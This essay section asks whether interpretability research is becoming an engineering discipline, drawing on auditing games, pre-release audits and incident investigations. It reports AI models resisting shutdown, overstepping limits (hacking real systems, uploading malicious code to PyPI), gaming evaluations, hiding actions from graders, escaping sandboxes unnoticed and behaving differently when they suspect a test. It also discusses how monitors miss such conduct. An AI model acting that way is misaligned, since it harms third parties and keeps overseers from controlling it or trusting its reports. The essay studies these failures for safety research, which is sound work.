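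### Alice, Bob and the training data

Casper made his point with a parable about a real fault. In 2015 a Google app labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a highly skilled researcher called Alice studies the network and finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces. She publishes a detailed explanation with five kinds of evidence. Someone then edits the network as her explanation suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that very few of the training photographs show Black people. He suggests adding more and training again, which mostly fixes the fault.

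Casper concludes that engineers should judge Alice's circuit by the same standard as a test score, an input that makes the model fail, or a remark about the data. Any of these is useful if it helps someone predict the model's behavior or repair it, and the circuit is not more useful just because Alice looked inside the model to find it.

The standard is a good one, but we can't tell from the parable how often Bob would win, because Casper chose the ending. (Google's own fix was cruder than Bob's. As of 2018, its app did not label anything as a gorilla.) Bob also has a large advantage because anyone who uses the app can see the fault. If a model concealed its fault, he would not know what to look for in the data. Casper doubts that studying internal mechanisms is uniquely useful even against deception, and researchers have since found a way to test this.

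### Looking for a planted fault

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and investigators try to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can compare the investigators' methods.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. When users asked about this aim, it denied having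 it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit it, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the aim.

This result doesn't show that interpretability made the difference, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. A team could have found the invented documents by searching the data, without looking at any activations. The organisers later tried eight techniques themselves and found a black-box method that worked. They had trained the model not to reveal the secret when writing the assistant's side of a conversation, but it did reveal it when they had it write the user's side.

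*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving the same AI agent different sets of tools. The agent investigates 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another language model to write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that did well when researchers tested them alone did not help the agent.

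The same study found that behaviours planted through documents were easier to uncover than those planted through examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues planted their behaviour partly through documents, so their three winning teams may have had a fairly easy task.

A newer tool has done better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that translates activations into ordinary English. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, *V*, turns an activation *a* into a written description, and the second, *R*, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training makes the recovered activation as close as possible to the original:

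*R(V(a)) ≈ a*

If the description omits something important, *R* can't recover it, so *V* learns to include it. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. They could succeed even without the training data, which removes one of the doubts about the 2025 game.

But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose *V* describes an activation as "a canoe trip on a river, written by someone who is lonely", and *R* has learned to ignore remarks about the writer's mood. *V* could have invented the loneliness without making the recovered activation any less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt, and engineers who use the tool should do the same.

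An interpretability method can find fewer faults than a black-box baseline and still be useful. Suppose black-box tools find 60 of 100 planted faults and interpretability tools find 50. If all 50 are among the 60, the interpretability tools add nothing. If the 50 include half of the 40 faults that the black-box tools missed, the two together find 80. Auditors most need to know how many faults the second method adds to the first, and a study that reports only which method found more leaves this out.

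### Audits before release

In real models, findings can't be checked against a known answer, so it is harder to tell what interpretability contributed. A frequently cited success came in 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction related to this recognition from the model's activations. The rate then rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's account of its shift in research strategy.

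Anthropic still released the model, so the finding did not reverse the largest decision, but it did correct a result that would have been falsely reassuring. The 8% may not hold exactly for the model customers use, because it was measured on a steered version.

Steering was one of the simplest methods that use a model's internals. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that it worked better here than more complex techniques, including the sparse autoencoders the field had spent years on. Without access to activations, Anthropic could have tried to write more realistic tests. That might have worked, but it takes longer, and a later model may learn to recognise the new tests too.

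Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the translation tool helped auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 diagnose safety-related behaviours and revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. The auditors could not have seen this directly by reading the output, although once they knew where to look, they could confirm it by changing the prompt.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, produced more alarming findings. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that interpretability tools found features for concealment and strategic manipulation that were active while the model broke rules. In one training episode, the model's internal activity suggested that it was working out how to hide its actions from the program grading it, but its written notes did not mention this. Nearly all the severe incidents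 came from earlier internal versions, and Anthropic called the final model greatly improved.

Other incidents from the same audit could be detected without interpretability tools. When someone asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped several, which would be obvious from a log. Interpretability was most useful when what the model wrote differed from what it computed. Even in those cases, it is hard to tell what Anthropic would have done differently without the evidence, because companies publish what they find with their tools much more readily than which decisions depended on it.

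### Two investigations with opposite lessons

Engineers have traditionally learned a great deal from accidents, and AI companies have begun to have them too. In two investigations, researchers had to decide whether to believe a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that the machine would shut down before the model could finish. The model had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it to keep working. It occasionally did this even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down". The behaviour looks like self-preservation, which makes it a natural subject for interpretability.

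The team started with the chain of thought because studying the activations of such a large model would have been expensive. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they did not investigate further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the case to argue that researchers should try the easy methods first.

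Anthropic's case was much more serious. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It needed an email account to do this, and first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number required to register one. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

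The model's chain of thought repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that explanation and blamed the incidents mainly on operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) admits that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, with the model interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

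Most of the evidence for this came from experiments that used only inputs and outputs:

- Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited what it had seen. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it admit more possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
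- They asked the model follow-up questions. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

The interpretability results agreed with the other evidence, but Anthropic says they only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The company would probably have reached the same conclusion without them. They did add a different kind of evidence, which is useful when every other method depends on what the model says or does.

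Anthropic responded by adding pre-release tests, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. It also improved its monitoring and set stricter requirements for the partners who run its exercises. It made these changes mainly because of what the model did, which investigators could read in the transcripts. The company looked for a root cause in training but found no single cause.

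The company also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Type of monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught such behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 but caught the others |

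The last monitor missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning misled it into treating nothing as real. A monitor that used activations might have been harder to mislead, though nobody has shown this for the Mythos 5 incident. Other monitors caught all three incidents in the table, so internal monitoring doesn't look indispensable from this evidence.

DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods still holds after both cases, but investigators should also, where they can, run experiments that change the model's situation before trusting its explanation or a set of suggestive features. Reading the chain of thought gave the right answer about Gemini but the wrong one about Mythos 5. In both cases, the experiments gave more reliable evidence.

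### Customers for interpretability

OpenAI also had an accident in July 2026, when hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. While staff tried to understand what had happened, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the recent work on neurons, and considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*.

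On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations working inside OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

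Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That would be a criticism of an independent audit, but it is encouraging for engineering because a contractor's customer can tell whether the work helped. The arrangement is only weeks old, so it shows that OpenAI wants the help, but it doesn't yet show that the help works.

Goodfire had already published two works that suggest what OpenAI may be buying. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model cheats to get a high score in training instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and they say the probes are efficient enough to run in real time at scale. A company could use such a probe to discard corrupted training runs or to find training tasks that reward cheating.

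The other project brings Alice and Bob closer together. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its language models along with the data and methods used to train them. Goodfire used these to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It predicted changes in the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training.

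Under Casper's standard, it doesn't matter whether this is called interpretability or data analysis. The fault came from the data, as Bob would have guessed, but a person can't read through a modern training set as easily as a folder of photographs. Tools that find the few responsible examples are therefore useful whether or not they explain the network. To show that internal methods are worth using, researchers would still need to compare them with an ordinary search of the data and count how many examples each method has to remove before the fault disappears.

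### Two teams change their aims

The DeepMind team turned to practical safety problems partly because complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. In its December 2025 announcement, it also proposed a way to check its progress. A project should start from a goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as recognising when a model is secretly working against its developers. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models, on which success should make them more confident that they are getting closer to that goal.

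This emphasis comes from the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. In about the first six months, its researchers lowered the reconstruction error, but they couldn't say how small it needed to be and learned little about whether autoencoders could do what they had hoped. They learned far more from the disappointing tests on harmful prompts.

A proxy can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such statements but miss models that lie without writing them.

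For open-ended research, the team suggests setting a time limit and then trying to show that the results make some real task easier. In its own work, it aims for a clear sign within two weeks of whether a direction is working, which seems very short for basic science. The team accepts that important discoveries may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it thinks the next researcher to join the field is more likely to follow curiosity too far than not far enough.

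A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

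Lindsey's reasons come partly from the investigations just described, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He also worries about the black-box methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. If models write down less of what they compute, people who only read the text will miss more.

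The two teams came to practical work in somewhat different ways. DeepMind's shutdown investigation encouraged researchers to use internal methods only when necessary, while Lindsey thinks researchers will need these methods more and more.

### The case for understanding the whole machine

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on scaling sparse autoencoders, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares black-box investigation to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small clue, and the clues can add up to a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, a programmer can watch the program run and discover assumptions she did not know she was making. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

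Gao's second argument is that future models may differ greatly from current ones, and a method is more likely to keep working on them if people know why it works. They may also at least get some warning before it fails. As a sign that the aim is not hopeless, he cites research in which he and his colleagues trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than in ordinary models. But these models need far more computing power to reach the same ability, so they do not yet offer a way to understand a commercial model.

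Another objection is that the new standard selects for the wrong work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers take on extra burdens and then have to beat black-box methods that don't have them, so the projects that continue are those that beat the baseline, whether or not they increased anyone's understanding. The essay also says the translation tool fails on both understanding and performance, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. This seems too harsh on a method that helped auditors find things they could confirm in other ways. But the warning about selection is fair. The Durand and Lesley charts would have been hard to produce under a rule that every propeller test must improve an aircraft within two weeks.

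*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, considers the more moderate view that, for now, collecting messy evidence takes fewer resources than working out deeper theories. It argues that even people who hold this view should hope someone else is developing the theory. It compares having no one do so to structural engineers deciding that they can do without models. Roman builders made bridges without models, but they could not calculate how much load a new design would bear.

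Readers of the DeepMind post had a similar argument. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their work would change the world, and thought that demanding such an explanation would steer people away from major discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical improvements. Both are probably right, and very few of those involved want either kind of work to stop, so the dispute is about how many people should do each.

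### Maturity or retreat

Some of the shift fits Shaw's account of how a discipline forms, in which practitioners with limited time make trade-offs, customers pay to have problems solved, and cheaper methods replace ones that cost too much. Interpretability had little of this in 2020. Insisting on baselines is also an improvement on judging an explanation by how convincing it looks.

Other parts look more like craft because they depend on a few exceptional people. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team tends to pick an interesting question, try features, probes, steering and anything else that might help, and follow their curiosity until they know what is going on. They find measurable tasks useful for checking an answer but not much help in finding it. This approach has produced some of the field's best applied work. The DeepMind team admires it but doubts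 that most readers could safely copy it.

The documented uses also come late in the process, when auditors find a problem in a finished model or investigators explain an accident. An engineer in Shaw's sense would calculate from a training plan how the model is likely to behave, then change the plan. Goodfire's work with Ai2's data and Lindsey's continued interest in how training shapes a model are steps in this direction. Either could lead back to the general understanding that both teams no longer treat as their main goal.

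How much a company loses by postponing that goal depends on how long black-box methods keep working. The DeepMind researchers could explain the shutdown case with little effort because Gemini's confusion was visible in its chain of thought. A later model's chain of thought might not show the same confusion, and methods that examine the model's internals, which were less useful than reading the chain of thought in 2025, could then be more useful. A team that waits until then to build these methods will have to learn to use them during an investigation.

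## Where does the comparison with older engineering fields break down?

Vincenti mostly studied what he called normal design, in which engineers know from the start how a device works and roughly what it will look like, and try to improve it. In radical design, they also have to work out the arrangement, and the device may not work at all. Most of the knowledge in Vincenti's six categories came from decades of normal design on one familiar kind of machine.

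Language models seem to differ from the systems that older engineering fields study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Developers also replace their models within months, so a table of measurements may be out of date before anyone uses it.

### What survives a new model

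The design of language models has been fairly stable, much more so than what they learn. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, and most changes since then have been improvements to its parts. A new model usually still has layers, attention heads and a residual stream, so a researcher can run her old patching code on it with a few changes.

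Aviation went through a bigger change when jets replaced propellers in the 1940s. Knowledge remained useful if it was about something that hadn't changed. Durand's propeller charts could not help anyone choose a jet engine, but the US military's 1969 specification still limited stick force per g, because fighter pilots still pulled on sticks.

Methods have lasted best in interpretability. Researchers used linear probes on ELMo in 2019, and Google and Anthropic use them on their main models today. The practice of testing tools on networks with random weights spread from image classifiers to language models. Catalogues of features have lasted worst because each applies to only one model.

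A few findings about mechanisms have also lasted. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Anthropic researchers described these heads in very small transformers in 2021 and reported them in models with up to 13 billion weights a year later. Still, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) treats it as only a hypothesis that the same features and circuits reappear across different types of network. It also notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas companies now use models as agents on long, varied tasks.

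A single model release can make measured error rates out of date. In one experiment, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. A monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape.

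An engineer who relied on the earlier figure would have underestimated the monitor's failures by a factor of at least three. She has to measure again for each new model, so a written test procedure is more useful to her than last year's result.

### Models that suspect a test

Language models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, whereas a ten-pound weight presses just as hard in a calibration laboratory as anywhere else. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

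On its own, this figure shows only that the model raised the possibility. The model may not have believed it or changed its behaviour. If the model also raised the possibility in 96% of its ordinary work, the test would still be fairly representative.

But suspicion of being tested can change behaviour, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an easy opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

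Anthropic looked for the same effect inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how clearly the readouts connected test awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the connection was clear enough in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The method is also hard to calibrate, because nobody can independently check what the model suspected.

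This makes it harder to calibrate a lie detector. Suppose an engineer stages 1,000 conversations, and the model lies in 5% of them and suspects it is being tested in 96%. If lying and suspicion are unrelated, only 40 conversations are free of suspicion, and only about two of those contain a lie, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

Her probe may also learn to detect whether the model suspects a test, rather than whether it is lying. This can happen if she trains it on lies from staged conversations and honest replies to ordinary customers. The probe would then do very well in the laboratory but miss lies told to customers. She can reduce this problem by including honest replies from the staged conversations, but she still has too few examples of lies the model told without suspecting a test.

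Car regulators have had a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads, and the European Union later added road tests to its rules. Programmers had written the software that detected the emissions test, whereas developers of a language model may not know which features of a test let the model detect it.

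Anthropic ran its misuse classifiers on a month of real traffic, which is something like a road test. Real traffic gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor one of misses, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations it contains.

More realistic tests are another option. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did little better than chance at telling the test transcripts from real use. Those models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones may do better. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such high awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

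Evaluators can also count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They studied an incident during AISI's own testing in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The recommendation does not help with good behaviour in a test, which remains hard to interpret.

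Copying a model's activations to a file does not change its computation, which gives interpretability an advantage over reading what the model writes. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model can still respond to clues that it is in a test, and training it to satisfy a probe could teach it to avoid detection.

### Fields that did not become engineering

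Bridges, propellers and steam engines are all successes, so a historian who studied only these could easily overestimate how often collecting data and rules of thumb turns a field into an engineering discipline.

Software is a useful counterexample. In 1990 Shaw thought it could become an engineering discipline but had not yet done so. She returned to the question in IEEE Software in 2009, in an article still titled *Continuing Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*. In 2015, 47 years after the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, she concluded that software was still not an engineering discipline. Some areas had progressed, including software architecture, the study of how to organise large programs. In 1996 Shaw and David Garlan published a textbook that sorted such programs into recurring styles, such as pipelines and layers. Engineers could look up a style and its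 usual advantages, but they still could not calculate how reliable the finished program would be.

Software may have been slow to mature because companies can sell a faulty program and fix it later, and because new computers kept bringing new problems. Both conditions also apply to interpretability. But billions of people use software, so a field can be useful without meeting Shaw's standard. Interpretability could also stay as uneven as software, with only a few dependable specialities, such as misuse detection.

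Some fields do much worse than software. At a machine learning conference in December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made useful discoveries in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

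Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions had almost always come before the theory that explained them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that such criticism could do damage. By his account, researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade, despite good results, because they preferred methods with better theoretical guarantees.

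LeCun was right about the history, but his examples are all inventions that worked. Physicians bled patients for about two thousand years, and no later theory showed that it helped with most of their illnesses. We can't tell from the lack of a theory whether a practice is more like the steam engine or bloodletting.

Rahimi was asking mainly for simpler experiments, and one of his examples shows why. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling activations during training, made networks train faster. Its inventors said this was because it kept the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding noise that made the distributions unstable again. The networks still trained about as well, so the explanation was probably wrong.

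Interpretability researchers now run many experiments of this kind, and because of the results they have dropped some popular saliency maps and reduced their work on sparse autoencoders. This is a good sign. Alchemists, by contrast, kept trying to make gold through centuries of failure. But rejecting tools that don't work doesn't guarantee that the field will find ones that do.

### Medicine as a comparison

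Biologists and doctors work on things that nobody designed, so they may be a better model for interpretability than bridge builders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because it uses the methods of natural science on artificial, mathematical objects. Researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and change any part. A biologist in the same position would know every reaction in every cell of the body. Even so, all this information about the parts does not explain what the whole network does.

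General anaesthesia is reliable, although scientists still don't fully understand how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Surgeons have used it since 1846, and in the 1960s researchers defined a standard measure of dose, the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC). It is the concentration of anaesthetic in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon makes an incision.

For a 40-year-old, the MAC of isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, is about 1.2%. It falls by about 6% with each decade of age, so for a 70-year-old it is

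*1.2% × 0.94³ ≈ 1.0%*

A dose of about 1.3 times the MAC keeps roughly 95% of patients still. Anaesthetists can look up these numbers, adjust them for the patient, and watch breathing and blood pressure throughout the operation in case the adjustment is wrong.

They even had a rough way to predict how strong a new drug would be. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. The rule was useful even though researchers later found exceptions and no longer generally accept the explanation it suggested, that the drugs work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of cells.

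Interpretability researchers could define a similar dose for steering, such as the strength at which half of a model's replies show the intended behaviour, and list what raises or lowers it. Some experiments already use an equivalent of the placebo by comparing a steering direction with a random direction of the same length.

The comparison with medicine also has a weakness. Human bodies respond to isoflurane much as they did fifty years ago, so doctors can keep adding to the same tables. A steering dose measured on one model may be wrong for its successor, and interpretability has no tested equivalent of the olive-oil rule to predict the right dose for the new model. Medicine is a good guide to testing treatments that nobody fully understands, but aeronautics is a better guide to applying results from one design to another.

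### When AI agents do the research

None of the older fields could hand its experiments over to a machine. AI agents can now look for features, write explanations and test them. If an agent follows written instructions, skill that used to pass from mentor to student may become a procedure that anyone can run. But the skill may instead end up encoded in the agent's network, where nobody can read it.

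*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do the common task of finding the best feature for a concept, such as text in Portuguese, among the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2. Agents could write test texts, see which features activated, and revise their choice as often as they liked. A good test includes confusing cases, such as an English text about Portuguese, which should not activate the feature.

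Tan and colleagues tried ten agents on 20 concepts and compared their choices with features that experts had selected. For steering, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each reply expressed the concept. The score was

*100 × (rating with the feature − better of the two control ratings) ÷ 4*

The controls were an unsteered model and one steered in a random direction. The table gives the highest score that any agent reached on each measure.

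| Measure | Expert's features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all features on relevant texts | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Separating the concept from other texts | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but much worse at finding ones that steer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents. During the search they could measure what activated a feature but could not try steering with it, and some of the expert features came from a public list of features already known to steer well. Better tools might close part of the gap.

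Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often designed sensible experiments and then misread the results. Better tools would not solve this problem. Deciding what a measurement means takes judgment that beginners learn from mentors, and the agents seem not to have fully learned it.

Agents do better when they can check their own work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. This was training research, not interpretability, but it suggests that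 judgment matters less when a trustworthy score is available.

Interpretability rarely has such a score. One substitute is to check whether an agent reaches the same explanation of a circuit as earlier researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that its agent seemed competitive with earlier analyses by this standard, but argues that replication is an unreliable test. The agent may have read the published answer during training. The published answer may also be wrong, as the permutation dispute showed, and an agent that found a better one would score lower.

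Agents can also check people's work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an interpretability paper along with its code and data, reruns the work and tests whether the findings generalise. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This turns part of a reviewer's skill into a repeatable procedure, which is useful because human reviewers seldom have time to rerun a paper's code.

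Barez and colleagues warn that one agent's mistakes can spread to every feature it labels, whereas human researchers make somewhat different mistakes from one another. They suggest that experts check a random sample, perhaps 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones other tests have already confirmed. For a million features, that would be 50,000 explanations, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than two years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 would take about two weeks and would estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about two percentage points. It would probably miss a rare but dangerous error, so experts would still need to examine the features that matter most for safety.

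An agent's skill is easier to copy than a person's, and its transcripts record every experiment it ran. But the transcripts may not show why it trusted one result and ignored another, and a company can withdraw the underlying model at any time. Researchers could test how much of the skill their written instructions capture by giving the same instructions to agents built on different companies' models. If only one agent gets good results, much of the skill is in its model rather than in the instructions.

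## What milestones would show that interpretability has matured?

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' own history dates the explosion to 10 March, but the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) and the boiler's insurer both give the 20th. The disaster helped produce a boiler code that nearly every American state now enforces in some form.

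### From an explosion to a code

The insurer published its account in April 1905, and *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010) reproduces it. An inspector had examined the boiler on 28 December and found no defects. As far as the records show, nobody used it again until the day before the explosion.

Engineers could calculate the load on such a boiler. The pressure of the steam tries to burst the steel cylinder along its length, and the stress in the steel is

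*stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness*

The boiler was 72 inches across, with plates 3/8 inch thick. According to the New England Historical Society, it ran that morning at 80 pounds per square inch, and its steel was rated at 60,000. The stress in the plates was therefore about 7,700 pounds per square inch. Even if the riveted joint was only 70% as strong as the plate, the factor of safety was about 5.5.

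That figure holds only for a sound joint. The plates overlapped at the edges, and a crack could start on the hidden surface where they touched and grow most of the way through the steel before the boiler leaked. At the inquest, five boiler experts agreed that no known test could find such a crack. The insurer had a motive to stress this because its inspector had passed the boiler, but two of the five experts were state inspectors. The district attorney charged nobody and blamed whoever had devised that type of boiler.

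Engineers had known about these cracks for years. An 1897 article reprinted in Farm Collector describes one in a plate from a working boiler believed to be in good condition. But the law changed only after more deaths. Another boiler exploded in nearby Lynn in December 1906, and the governor raised boiler safety in his address the next month, according to *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (2012). Massachusetts passed an inspection law in 1907, over manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference". Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports that the state's first rules filled three pages.

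ASME started work on a national boiler code in 1911. The first edition is dated 1914 but came out in 1915, and its 114 pages included rules for allowable working pressures. States then made the code binding by referring to it in their regulations. For example, the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* (2021) requires builders of one kind of steam generator to follow the ASME code.

The remedy for hidden cracks was a joint in which the plates meet edge to edge under a riveted strap instead of overlapping. A contributor to the web page that reproduces the insurer's account blames the cracks not on the overlap but on punching the rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them. Inspectors could see what kind of joint a boiler had, but they could not tell how its rivet holes had been made years earlier. The contributor is an enthusiast defending an old design, so his history needs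 checking, but the reasoning is sensible because a limit works best when it restricts something an inspector can verify.

A ban on training a model against the probe that monitors it may be enforceable sooner than a ban on deception. An auditor who cannot reliably detect deception inside a model could still check the training records for that practice.

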